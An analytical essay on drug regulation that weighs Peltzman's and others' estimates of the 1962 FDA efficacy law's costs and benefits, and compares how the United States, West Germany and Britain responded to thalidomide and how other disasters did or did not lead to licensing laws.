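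But a second trial is expensive, and it is hard to justify giving patients a placebo once the first has shown that a drug saves lives. In 1997 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with confirmatory evidence, if the agency judged this sufficient. Congress did not specify how strong the confirmatory evidence must be, again leaving the FDA to work out the standard.

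Artificial intelligence has given companies a new reason to ask for less testing, because it can find promising molecules much faster than anyone can try them on patients. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi expect companies to press for smaller trials, and sometimes for none. They want the FDA to say which uncertainty each required test should resolve, and to drop the test if something else can resolve it. They think laboratory comparisons may be enough for a near copy of an existing biological drug, but that an Alzheimer's drug that works in a way nobody has tried in people needs a real trial.

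## Studies of the law's costs and benefits

This testing was expensive. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, cite an estimate that a new chemical entity cost about $1.2 million to develop in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972. In that decade, American companies brought out far fewer new drugs. Economists have argued since the early 1970s about how much of this the 1962 law caused and whether patients got enough in return.

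### Peltzman's calculation

The best-known study is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which starts by counting new drugs. The table gives his counts as yearly averages. The "other" drugs are mostly new combinations of old ingredients.

| Years | New chemical entities a year | Other new drugs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
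| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |

The fall in new drugs after 1962 could have had another cause, so Peltzman estimated how many would have appeared without the law. He assumed that companies develop more drugs when they expect a larger market, and that the drugs appear after a delay. He measured market size using figures such as the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors. He fitted this relationship to data from 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict later years. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that he predicted about 41 new chemical entities a year and that only 16 appeared. Peltzman attributed the whole gap of 25 a year, or 61 percent, to the law.

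The predicted 41 is almost the same as the actual 1951–62 average of 42. The model therefore adds little to a simple before-and-after comparison, and its result depends on the assumption that nothing else important changed around 1962.

Peltzman then estimated, in dollars, what patients lost by not having the missing drugs. Grabowski explains in *Drug Regulation and Innovation* that Peltzman used consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would pay for something and what they do pay. A patient who would pay up to $5 for a drug that costs $3 gains $2, and loses that $2 if the drug never appears. Peltzman estimated demand curves for new drugs before and after the law, and used them to add up these gains for all the patients who might have bought the missing drugs.

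He also estimated the law's benefit, which was the money people no longer wasted on ineffective drugs. He reasoned that if companies had been misleading doctors about new drugs, sales of those drugs should have fallen once doctors learned the truth. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference. Ratings by hospitals, state welfare panels and the American Medical Association also suggested that less than 10 percent of new chemical entities were ineffective, both before and after 1962.

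His yearly totals for American consumers were:

- a loss of $300–400 million from drugs that never appeared
- a gain of under $100 million from buying fewer ineffective drugs
- a loss of $50 million from higher prices, because older drugs faced less competition.

Peltzman estimated the net loss from the 1962 amendments at $250–350 million a year, about 6 percent of drug sales. He concluded that consumers would be better off under the pre-1962 law.

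Peltzman also tried to allow for safety, although Seidman points out in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that this part was highly speculative. He weighed an occasional disaster like thalidomide against delays to major advances, without knowing how often either would happen. He thought Americans would probably gain by accepting more risk of disaster in return for getting important drugs sooner.

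### Other explanations for the decline

The FDA responded to Peltzman in early 1973 at hearings before Senator Gaylord Nelson's subcommittee. The subcommittee's staff saw the hearings as a chance to refute him. The agency objected that innovation had been declining before 1962. Peltzman's counts support this for the "other" drugs, whose number fell by about a third between 1955–58 and 1959–62. They show no such fall for new chemical entities, although a four-year average can hide a low count in the final year.

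Alexander Schmidt, who became FDA commissioner that year, later pointed out that new drugs had also become scarcer in Britain, France and West Germany. He thought researchers had used up the easy discoveries. Critics of the law replied that these countries had tightened their own rules after thalidomide. They also noted that American companies made roughly 40 percent of prescription-drug sales in Britain, so a law that held back their research would reduce the number of new drugs there too. Both replies are reasonable, but they show only that the foreign figures are compatible with Peltzman's view, not that the law caused the whole American decline.

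The economist Stanley Lebergott objected that, after thalidomide, companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Patients were warier of new drugs, doctors feared malpractice suits, and companies had reputations to protect. This objection is harder to answer because Peltzman's method cannot separate the effect of these changes from the law's effect, as both began in the same year.

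Martin Baily had already tried to separate the law's effect from the effect of easy discoveries running out. His 1972 study examined the number of new drugs per dollar of research, and used the number of drugs introduced in earlier years to measure how far the easy discoveries had been used up. In data up to 1969, both factors seemed to matter, and the law alone had multiplied the research cost of a new drug by 3.8. But when Grabowski and colleagues added data up to 1974, the number of earlier drugs no longer had a detectable effect. Easy discoveries may still have been running out, but Baily's measure of this was unreliable.

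### Whether the missing drugs mattered

A count of new molecules gives a cancer cure the same weight as a tenth antihistamine. The FDA told Senator Gaylord Nelson that the number of truly important new drugs had been stable for 22 years, which would mean that the law had mainly kept out trivial drugs.

Grabowski collected four lists of important drugs that the government drew up between 1971 and 1974. The table shows the totals of his yearly figures for the eight years before the law and the eight years after it.

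| List | Important drugs, 1955–62 | Important drugs, 1963–70 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 116 | 73 | −37% |
| 1972 | 49 | 39 | −20% |
| 1973 | 53 | 47 | −11% |
| 1974 | 35 | 34 | −3% |

The lists differ widely, with 21 important drugs from 1959 on the 1971 list and only four on the 1974 list. The fall also kept shrinking while critics were attacking the FDA for it, which gives some reason to doubt the lists. But even the 1971 list shows a much smaller fall than Peltzman's 61 percent. On the 1974 list, the number of important drugs dropped most in the mid-1950s, from about nine a year to about four, well before the law.

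Peltzman distrusted such lists and preferred to measure drugs' value by their sales. New chemical entities introduced in 1957–61 accounted for 20 percent of drug sales, and those introduced in 1967–71 accounted for 5.5 percent. The number of new drugs fell by nearly the same proportion, so the average new drug had no larger a share of sales than before. If the law had removed only trivial drugs, that average share should have risen.

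This is a fair argument, but it uses doctors' prescriptions to measure a drug's worth. Nelson pointed in reply to a drug that doctors prescribed often, though most experts thought it should hardly be used. Sales also depend on advertising, and a drug for a rare disease may save lives without selling much. The United States probably lost some valuable drugs, but a smaller share of them than of new drugs in general.

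### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues tested the other explanations by comparing the United States with Britain, which had a similar drug industry but different rules. From 1963 a British committee reviewed the safety of drugs before sale, but companies did not have to prove efficacy until 1971. If researchers were running out of discoveries, or if thalidomide had frightened people in both countries, British companies should have suffered too. Any additional decline in the United States could then be due to the law.

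Peltzman had made a rough comparison of this kind and found that American drug introductions fell by 54 percent relative to British ones. Grabowski and colleagues improved on it by counting only drugs discovered in each country and dividing that count by the industry's research spending there about five years earlier. The table restates their figures per $100 million of research spending, in 1963 dollars.

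| Years | American drugs per $100 million | British drugs per $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 23.2 | 40.8 |
| 1962–66 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| 1966–70 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| 1970–74 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the British figure fell to about a third of its starting level. If the American figure had fallen at the same rate, it would have been about 8.2 drugs per $100 million of research spending, but it was 3.9. On this simple comparison, something specific to the United States had roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug.

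They then fitted an equation to American data for 1954–74:

log(N/E) = −0.49 − 0.85D − 0.10T₁ − 0.15T₂

N is the number of new drugs and E is the earlier research spending. T₁ counts the years up to 1960 and T₂ counts the years after. D is 0 up to 1961 and 1 from 1962 on, so its coefficient measures the sudden drop that came with the law. The coefficient of T₂ was fixed at −0.15 to match the British decline of 15 percent a year. The logarithms are natural, so a drop of 0.85 means the cost of a new drug rose by a factor of e^0.85, or about 2.3. Other versions of the equation gave factors as low as 1.8.

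This is better evidence than Peltzman's, and it suggests that the law caused less of the decline. American research productivity fell about sixfold, and causes shared with Britain account for a factor of nearly three. The law's true effect may be larger, because the method assumes that neither Britain's own new rules nor the American law's effect on British companies contributed to the British decline. After Britain began requiring proof of efficacy in 1971, its research productivity fell faster than America's, as one would expect if such rules reduce productivity.

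The comparison's weak point is that the British figures begin in 1960, which leaves only two years from before the law. A couple of unusually good or bad years could change the result a good deal.

### The drug lag

In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the two countries from 1962 to 1971 to see which drugs American patients were missing. Of the new drugs that had become available in only one country, nearly four times as many were available in Britain as in the United States. People called this difference the "drug lag".

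Wardell reviewed the medical evidence on most of these drugs and judged that Americans should generally have had them. In his survey of doctors, the British considered the drugs important, while the Americans had not heard of most of them but usually wanted the ones they knew about. The drugs had caused some additional side effects in Britain, but he thought these were small compared with the harm from older drugs. He concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by its caution.

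His work answered Nelson's demand at the 1973 hearings that Peltzman name one significant drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, had mentioned practolol and oxprenolol, two heart drugs known as beta-blockers. American doctors already had a third, propranolol, but some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not tolerate it could take the other two. Practolol turned out to be an awkward example because it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its British maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

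FDA staff told Seidman that the lag in heart drugs was due to one official with the power to block them, who distrusted everything companies told him and thought there were enough drugs already. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drug between 1968 and 1972. Managers eventually intervened, and in 1974 Wardell told the Senate that the FDA had improved markedly. The head of the FDA's drug bureau appeared with him and took back the agency's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing.

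The lag persisted. The Rochester team's update in Regulation's *Rx* (1979) still found three to four times as many drugs exclusive to Britain as to the United States between 1962 and March 1979. *The drug lag*, a study of 1977–87, found that 114 drugs reached Britain first and 41 reached the United States first. Britain led by 5.1 years for respiratory drugs and by less than a year for drugs against infections. Its overall lead did not shorten during the 1980s.

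By then Britain had required proof of efficacy for years. The later lag must therefore have come from how strictly or slowly each agency applied its rules, or from companies' choices about where to sell first, rather than from only one country having an efficacy rule.

### Evidence of benefits

James Jondrow reached the opposite conclusion from Peltzman. In a 1972 doctoral thesis, he used the National Academy of Sciences' ratings of older drugs to estimate how much less Americans were spending on ineffective ones. He found that these savings were much larger than the additional research costs that companies passed on to consumers. But he left out the value of drugs that companies never developed, which made up most of the costs Peltzman counted. His result therefore shows that the efficacy rule saved people money on ineffective drugs, but not that the law's benefits exceeded its total costs.

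Peltzman's figure for this benefit, under $100 million a year, is probably too low. He assumed that doctors would notice when a drug did not work, but Seidman observes that doctors generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments. Even Upjohn's Panalba would have looked like a good drug by Peltzman's test, which was whether sales held steady.

Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins found another problem with the sales figures. When doctors are unsure about a new drug, some prescribe too much of it and others too little. These mistakes partly cancel out in total sales, so a steady total may hide many patients getting the wrong treatment. Peltzman accepted the point in principle but did not think it changed his main result. Grabowski agreed with him, provided that the law had caused the fall in new drugs and that most of the drugs that never reached the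 market would have worked.

None of these estimates includes the value of the injuries that volunteers avoided because companies had to test drugs on animals first, or the value to doctors of knowing from a proper trial what a drug does. About one in three drugs that entered human trials in the 1950s reached the market, compared with fewer than one in ten later. Some of the additional failures must have been bad drugs, but no study has established how many.

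The FDA refused to put a price on safety. One of its witnesses said he did not know "what dollar value to put on a child born without arms or legs". This is understandable, but the agency also asserted, without offering measurements, that the benefits of its system far outweighed the risks.

### Three effects that people confuse

Peltzman's 61 percent reflects several changes made by the 1962 law, which required companies to prove that drugs work, ended automatic approval and gave the FDA control over human trials. Writers often attribute the whole figure to the efficacy requirement. Grabowski thought the control over trials was the sharper break with the past, because reviewers had already been paying some attention to efficacy. No study has isolated the effect of the efficacy requirement.

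Applications were also getting longer before the efficacy rule could have had much effect. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962. It must have done most of the contraceptive's testing before Kennedy signed the law. By 1968 an application for an anaesthetic ran to about 72,000 pages, and the efficacy rule presumably contributed a good deal to that length.

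The FDA took about seven months to approve a new chemical entity before 1962 and 27 months from 1967. Longer review delays a drug, and patients who need it may die in the meantime, but it does not by itself stop the drug from being developed. Grabowski and colleagues included approval time in one version of their equation, which gave a cost increase of 1.86 times. They used approval time as a proxy for the FDA's overall strictness, so that figure does not isolate the effect of longer review on cost either.

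The best evidence on review time comes from later reforms. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines, and left the efficacy rule in place. Mulligan reports that Tomas Philipson and colleagues found in 2008 that these reforms brought consumers large gains with little loss of safety. So some of the delay could have been avoided without lowering the standard of proof.

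Mulligan's own study returns to Peltzman's question but doesn't update his estimate. It uses two cases in which the benefits of market entry are easier to measure. One is generic drugs, copies of medicines that have already passed the efficacy test. In 2015 the median generic application took 42 months to get through the FDA. Approvals later rose from 54 a month to 73, and inflation-adjusted drug prices fell after two years of increases. Mulligan estimates that consumers gained more from cheaper copies than they lost from weaker incentives to invent new drugs.

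The other case is the Covid-19 vaccines, which the FDA authorised in December 2020. Mulligan estimates what a further six months' delay would have cost. In his simplest calculation, he takes 250,000 American deaths in half a year, values each at $2.1 million given the victims' age and health, and assumes that a vaccine prevents 90 percent of them. That comes to $0.47 trillion. Adding the cost of closed businesses and schools raises the total to between $0.7 trillion and $2 trillion, which the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarises as about a trillion dollars.

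Delay can therefore be extremely expensive in an emergency. But that does little to show whether companies should have to prove efficacy, because the 90 percent figure in the calculation comes from controlled trials. Without them, nobody could have known whether the vaccine was worth a trillion dollars or nothing.

The broadest quantity these studies consider is the effect of all regulation since 1962. After citing Peltzman's result, Hooper and Henderson turn to the cost of developing an approved drug, which rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion in the 2000s and early 2010s, in 2013 dollars. They attribute this growth to the 1962 law. But a rule introduced in 1962 would be expected to raise costs once, so it can't easily explain why they were still rising fifty years later. Later regulations, diseases that are harder to treat and more complex science may all have contributed.

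### Whether the crisis made the law more costly

Even if Peltzman was right about everything, he showed only that the law was expensive. Showing that it was expensive because Congress passed it in a crisis would require comparing it with a similar law passed calmly, and none of these studies does that. The efficacy rule was in Kefauver's bill in April 1961, more than a year before the thalidomide panic. If requiring proof of efficacy is expensive, it would probably have been expensive in a law passed calmly too.

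The disaster could still have added costs in other ways. It could have frightened doctors and companies, as Lebergott suggested, and it may have made the FDA's reviewers more cautious. Approval times kept rising for five years after 1962, although the statute had not changed again. Reviewers had good reason to be slow, since people would blame them for another thalidomide but would hardly notice if a useful drug arrived late. Schmidt said that the FDA could not find a single congressional hearing in its history into its failure to approve a drug.

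Any licensing agency faces this imbalance, however its law came about, but the memory of thalidomide probably made it worse. The imbalance is also easier to correct than a badly written statute. The FDA ended its four-year lull in heart drug approvals by changing how it handled applications, without going to Congress.

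## Other countries and other disasters

Comparing the countries that thalidomide reached helps to separate the effect of the disaster from the effect of each country's laws and agencies. West Germany, where the disaster was worst, was not the first to act, and the United States acted despite suffering much less harm. Worse disasters therefore do not reliably lead to stricter laws.

### West Germany

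Estimates of how many West German children thalidomide harmed differ by a factor of two. Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn (2021), in *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, give a figure of about 5,000 children, many of whom died young. *Gerichtsverfahren im Contergan-Fall* (2017), a report by the German parliament's research service, gives about 2,500. The two figures may cover different groups, since some national totals include all affected births and others only the people a compensation scheme has recognised, according to btw.media. Even the lower figure is almost 150 times the FDA's count for the United States.

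West Germany's first national drug law dates from May 16, 1961, six months before Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to birth defects. Kirk, in a study of the German case, refutes the common assumption that thalidomide prompted the law. Voit, in *Rechtsgutachten Staatshaftungsfragen Duogynon*, a legal opinion for the German health ministry, traces it to the shift from pharmacy to factory production. Pharmacies by then made only 12 to 15 percent of medicines themselves, and legislators wanted some supervision of the factories that made the rest.

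Under the 1961 law, a company needed a licence to manufacture medicines and had to enter each product in a register at the Federal Health Office. If the product contained substances whose efficacy was not generally known, the company also had to attach a report on its tests and any side effects. The office checked that the report was there, but could not refuse a drug over alarming results. A parliamentary committee had decided that responsibility for safety and efficacy should lie clearly with the manufacturer. Only state governments could ban a medicine, and they needed proof that it was harmful.

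The office soon had to apply this procedure to Duogynon, a hormone product that the company Schering sold as a pregnancy test. A woman who bled after taking it was not pregnant. On November 30, 1961, three days after Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide, experts at a hearing said they suspected that Duogynon also caused birth defects. The link is still disputed. Officials and Schering discussed the drug for much of 1962, but on August 7 the office registered an injectable version because, according to Voit, it had no legal ground for refusing. In the United States, Kelsey could hold up Kevadon without any evidence of birth defects because the law required Merrell to show that its drug was safe.

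West Germany's first legal response to thalidomide took effect on June 28, 1964. Companies now had to submit a detailed report on their tests and on possible side effects, and the office that registered drugs could turn down an application if the testing was insufficient. The office still could not run its own tests. According to a 1974 dissertation that Voit cites, it had to register a properly tested drug even if the results cast serious doubt on the drug's safety.

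In 1971 the government drafted a bill that would have let the office refuse drugs with unacceptable side effects, but it lapsed when parliament dissolved early. The opposition then introduced a similar bill. A government bill reached committee in January 1975, and according to the Deutscher Bundestag, a subcommittee held 23 more working sessions on it after its first meeting. The resulting 1976 Act came into force on January 1, 1978, sixteen years after Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide. From then on, companies had to prove a drug's quality, efficacy and safety before selling it, and they could not legally sell a drug if there was a well-founded suspicion that it was harmful.

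The German drug regulator, BfArM, calls the thalidomide disaster "pivotal" for the introduction of licensing in its *History*. That is plausible, but licensing came sixteen years after the disaster, which left time for other causes to matter. In those years West Germans argued about the risks of the contraceptive pill and of Duogynon, and the European Economic Community issued directives on drug approval. If a law that comes so long after a disaster can still count as its result, most laws could be attributed to some disaster.

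West Germany responded to thalidomide with research, litigation and compensation. The German Research Foundation spent 21 million marks on a study that followed 14,800 women and their children from 1964 to 1973. Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn show that the study was poorly suited to the question that had prompted it. The analysis excluded women who kept taking prescription medicines or had gynaecological illnesses, who together accounted for 59 percent of the pregnancies. Doctors began monitoring 30 percent of the pregnancies only after the twelfth week, when thalidomide would already have done its damage. The final report devoted six of its 355 pages to medication.

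A court in Aachen discontinued the criminal trial of Grünenthal's staff in December 1970. The judges held that a manufacturer must normally act even on a slight suspicion of harm. They criticised the health authorities for excessive hesitation, but accepted that the lack of a legal basis might partly explain it. In 1971 parliament replaced the families' claims against the company with claims on a foundation.

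### Britain and the European directive

The usual estimate for Britain is about 2,000 affected babies, roughly half of whom died in infancy. Before thalidomide, British drug control relied heavily on manufacturers' sense of responsibility. The government first responded by setting up the Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963. No statute obliged companies to consult the committee, but the manufacturers' associations promised that their members would not test or sell a new drug against its advice. This was de facto licensing, in which the government controls which drugs are released although no statute requires its approval.

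Britain had a working voluntary check on the safety of new drugs within about two years of the disaster, and made it compulsory later, after the panic had passed. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968, and from 1971 companies needed a licence under it, which required proof of efficacy as well as safety. The British response was therefore much faster than the dates of the statutes alone suggest.

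On January 26, 1965, the European Economic Community adopted a directive requiring government authorisation for branded medicines. West Germany was a member, but Britain had not yet joined. Voit explains that a directive obliges governments to change their own law and does not directly bind companies.

| | United States | West Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected births | 17 by the FDA's count, probably more | About 2,500 to 5,000 | About 2,000 |
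| Control of new drugs in late 1961 | Safety review before sale | Registration without safety review | Left largely to manufacturers |
| First response | Amendments of October 1962 | Stricter registration, June 1964 | Voluntary safety committee, 1963 |
| Licensing that covers efficacy | 1962 | 1978 | 1971 |
| Delay after November 1961 | Under 1 year | 16 years | About 10 years |

### Why the least harmed country acted first

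Arthur Daemmrich, a historian of drug regulation, has compared the United States and West Germany in the most detail. His *A Tale of Two Experts* (2002) follows Kelsey and Lenz, the two doctors most closely associated with the disaster. Both faced threats to their professional credibility, but the degree of political attack differed. Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August 1962, while Grünenthal's lawyers were still attacking Lenz's impartiality at the end of the decade.

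Daemmrich's book *Pharmacopolitics* (2004) attributes the difference to "therapeutic cultures", his term for the settled relations among government, drug companies, doctors and patients. Americans expected a federal agency to protect patients from bad drugs, so a drug disaster was a reason to strengthen the agency. West Germans left much of this work to the medical profession. Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn draw the same contrast. It also fits the criticisms made by the Aachen judges, who thought the doctors' own drug commission should have warned about thalidomide quickly, although the commission had no legal powers.

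The historian Niklas Lenhard-Schramm reaches a similar conclusion from government records. In his account, which Stoff reviewed in 2026, West Germans before 1961 trusted the drug industry, doctors and pharmacists to regulate themselves. Thalidomide shook this consensus, but the state did not gain a larger role in practice until 1978.

Attitudes can't be the whole explanation, because the two countries also differed in how prepared they were for reform in 1962. Kefauver's bill had been before Congress for more than a year. The West German parliament had just written a drug law that deliberately left safety to the manufacturers. To adopt licensing, it would have had to reverse a decision less than a year old and build an agency as well. The Federal Health Office had begun in 1952 with responsibility for research, medical statistics and narcotics, and the power to ban drugs belonged to the states.

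The strength of the drug industry explains less than one might expect about why West German and American drug laws differed. West Germany's industry was the second largest in the world and had great prestige as part of the country's postwar recovery. But the American industry was the largest, and no member of Congress voted against the 1962 law. *The environments of reproductive and birth defects research* warns against drawing too sharp a contrast between the two countries, which had similar industries, science and environmental health movements. Those similarities make the institutional explanation more convincing, since factors the countries shared can't explain why their laws differed.

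The United States had fewer victims and a faster reform largely because it already had a drug regulator. Kirk credits stricter law, a central authority and a careful reviewer with sparing the country a catastrophe, and that authority, the FDA, also supplied drafts and a heroine for the 1962 law. The comparison therefore does not show that near misses produce stronger laws than disasters do.

Experience of harm did not make a country quicker to act on the next suspect drug either. Sweden restricted hormone pregnancy tests in 1972, Norway in 1973, the United States in 1975 and Britain in 1978. Schering stopped promoting its Duogynon tablets as a pregnancy test in West Germany in 1973 but kept selling Duogynon there until 1981.

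### The American disasters of 1901 and 1937

American history seems to better support the idea that disasters lead to licensing. In the autumn of 1901, thirteen children in St. Louis died of tetanus after doctors gave them diphtheria antitoxin made from the blood of an infected horse. On July 1, 1902, Congress passed the Biologics Control Act, which required makers of vaccines, serums and antitoxins to obtain a federal licence and submit to inspection.

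Congress had thus set up the first federal licensing system for these products within nine months. The law addressed the general danger of contamination, but it probably would not have stopped the contaminated antitoxin, because the St. Louis health department had made it for local use and the Act covered sales across state lines.

The next disaster came from a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early drug for infections. Its manufacturer dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and did not test it for safety. The Scientist reports that 71 adults and 34 children died. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the medicine and recovered 234 of the 240 gallons, so less than six gallons had killed more than a hundred people. Selling an untested poison was legal, so the agency could seize the medicine only because the label called it an elixir,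 which was supposed to contain alcohol.

Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June. A medical history of the case, *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), describes the Act as a reaction to the deaths. That account is an example of what Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event angers the public and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. They note that scholars use this narrative as an alternative to capture theory, which holds that industries get the regulation they want. They also note that the supposed tragedies vary widely and include both Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* and the gas leak at Bhopal.

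Disaster only partly explains the 1938 Act. The FDA had been asking for a new law since 1933. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, lists what the agency wanted, including quality standards for food, a ban on false therapeutic claims, factory inspections and control over cosmetics, medical devices and advertising. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes a five-year struggle between interest groups over these proposals. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the groups had settled most of their arguments by 1937, but that the bill was stuck in Congress and the deaths hastened its passage. The disaster therefore probably determined when the Act passed, but it was not the source of most of the Act's provisions.

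The bill of 1933 had no licensing in it, and Congress added the section on new drugs only after the poisonings. Without them, Congress might well have passed a food and drug law in the late 1930s that let companies sell untested medicines. This makes 1938 better evidence than 1962 that a crisis can produce licensing, because proof of efficacy was already in Kefauver's bill when the 1962 crisis came.

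Public anger may not have been the main link between the deaths and the law. Carpenter later argued that the FDA and its allies used each disaster to get powers they already wanted, but this only partly fits the 1937 case. The FDA had long sought a stronger law, but its published list of the changes it wanted does not include approval before sale, which it apparently began to ask for because of the disaster.

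### Policy windows and focusing events

Political scientists have general theories of why some problems lead to laws and others don't. John Kingdon developed the best known in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), using 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. In his account, problems, solutions and politics develop largely independently. Officials notice a problem because of a disaster or a striking statistic. Specialists work on solutions for years, often before anyone has a use for them. The political mood changes with elections and campaigns. When all three come together, they open a policy window, a short period in which a stalled proposal can pass. Someone still has to use the window, and Kingdon calls these people policy entrepreneurs.

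Kefauver's staff leaked the thalidomide story when their bill needed votes, which is almost a textbook example of using a crisis to pass legislation. West Germany had a worse thalidomide problem in 1962, but no solution that its legislators were willing to adopt.

In Kingdon's theory, a policy window can open without a disaster, for example when a new government takes office. The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome after the event, because one can always say that problems, solutions and politics came together if a bill passed, or that something was missing if it failed. To predict anything with the theory, one has to judge beforehand whether a solution is ready and whether the politics are favourable.

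Thomas Birkland studied the disasters themselves more systematically. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same time. It must also harm a particular area or group of people, or suggest that greater harm to them is possible. This definition covers near misses, so it includes thalidomide in the United States.

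Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured how much attention events received in the news and in Congress, and analysed testimony at congressional hearings to see whether an event changed who spoke and what they proposed.

He found that the effect of an event depended heavily on who was already organised around the issue. Earthquake scientists and engineers used each large earthquake to press for safer buildings and more research. Hurricanes often did more damage, but no comparable group of advocates had formed around them, and the hearings that followed dealt mostly with relief for the latest victims. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989 helped end a deadlock of more than a decade, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, supporters and opponents of nuclear power argued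 over what it meant, and neither side clearly won.

Birkland's results fit the thalidomide comparison well. Drug reformers in Washington already had hearings, witnesses and a draft bill, while West German families had to form their own organisations after the disaster. But Birkland mainly measured attention and debate. A disaster can lead to many hearings without a law, and few of the laws he studied introduced licensing.

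### The disasters that histories leave out

Another advantage of Birkland's design is that it starts from disasters rather than laws. *History of Federal Regulation*, a typical chronology, lists American drug laws from the Biologics Act of 1902 onwards, so it omits any disaster after which Congress did nothing.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a study covers twenty industries for fifty years, or 1,000 industry-years. A serious disaster happens in 100 of them, and a licensing law follows ten of those disasters. In the other 900, legislators pass two licensing laws. A historian who studied the twelve laws would find that ten, or 83 percent, followed a disaster, and might conclude that disasters lead to licensing. But anyone who expected a licensing law after a disaster would be wrong nine times out of ten.

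In this example, a disaster still raises the yearly chance of a law about 45-fold, from roughly 0.2 percent to 10 percent. So disasters can be the main cause of licensing laws even if most of them lead to no law. Nobody has compiled the real figures for licensing, which would require a list of serious disasters made without regard to what governments did afterwards.

Choosing only memorable events causes a similar problem. The Option Space, an online newsletter, compared nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and other cases to see when they led to international agreements. It deliberately included cases with different outcomes, which is better than choosing only cases that led to treaties. But it also chose cases that were well documented and often cited in writing on AI policy, and events that changed nothing are less likely to be documented well or cited often.

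### Licensing without a disaster

Even without complete figures, counterexamples can test the strict claim that legislatures never adopt strong licensing without a crisis, and nuclear power is the clearest. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed American companies to own reactors, but only with a construction permit and an operating licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. The first large civilian nuclear power station in the United States did not open until 1957. Congress therefore required approval before the industry existed and before it had any accidents.

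Two features of the case limit how far it generalises. First, legislators did not need a reactor accident to imagine the danger, because everyone knew what nuclear weapons had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Second, the 1954 Act relaxed an existing control. The government had previously held a monopoly on reactors, so licensing was better for companies than the prohibition it replaced, and no established business stood to lose. Licensing an industry that already sells its products freely is harder.

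Food additives come closer to a case of licensing without a disaster. In 1958 Congress required companies to show that a new additive was safe and obtain FDA permission for it, with an exemption for substances that experts generally recognised as safe. The law followed hearings that had begun in 1950, when companies were already using hundreds of chemicals in food. There had been much worry about cancer but no mass poisoning comparable to Elixir Sulfanilamide. The 1960 law on color additives is a weaker example, because an orange dye in Halloween sweets had made a number of children ill in 1950.

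Norway reached strict drug control by a different route. Under its "need clause", the authorities could refuse a drug that the country did not need, which went further than the American law of 1962. *Less Is More*, a study of Norwegian drug policy, attributes much of the postwar policy to reformers inside the health service. Many officials in the Health Directorate, including its director, Karl Evang, had studied public health at Johns Hopkins University. Their positions allowed them to act on their view that advertising and patients' demands led doctors to prescribe badly.

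Governments have also made international agreements before a disaster. The Option Space mentions the treaties on Antarctica and outer space. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, followed a scientific discovery. Chemists had suggested in 1974 that these chemicals could damage the ozone layer, but industry resisted regulation for a decade until researchers found the hole over Antarctica in 1985. By then the United Nations had a forum for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed substitutes it could sell at a profit. The discovery was alarming, but unlike thalidomide, the ozone hole had no identifiable victims.

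The strict claim is therefore false, at least for additives and nuclear power. A weaker claim still holds, which is that licensing an established industry without a crisis takes unusually favourable conditions or many years of work. West Germany's drug law of May 1961 was written without a crisis and did not let the government refuse a dangerous drug, which is consistent with the weaker claim.

### Crises with little lasting regulation

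A crisis is not always enough to bring stricter regulation. In 1989 contaminated batches of L-tryptophan, a food supplement that people took for sleep and depression, caused a painful blood and muscle disease in more than 1,500 Americans and killed over thirty. Five years later, after a campaign by supplement makers and their customers, Congress passed a law that let companies sell most supplements without FDA approval. To remove one as unsafe, the FDA has to prove that it is dangerous, whereas after Elixir Sulfanilamide Congress had put the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

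Nuclear accidents of similar severity have also had different results. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and the other on providing help after one. The accident at Fukushima in 2011 received the same maximum rating on the international scale but led only to a non-binding action plan. The Option Space attributes the quick response in 1986 to fallout that crossed borders and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both Cold War blocs trusted to draft a treaty. The two conventions filled the gap that the Soviet Union had exposed when it kept quiet about the explosion, but they did not create an international licence for reactors.

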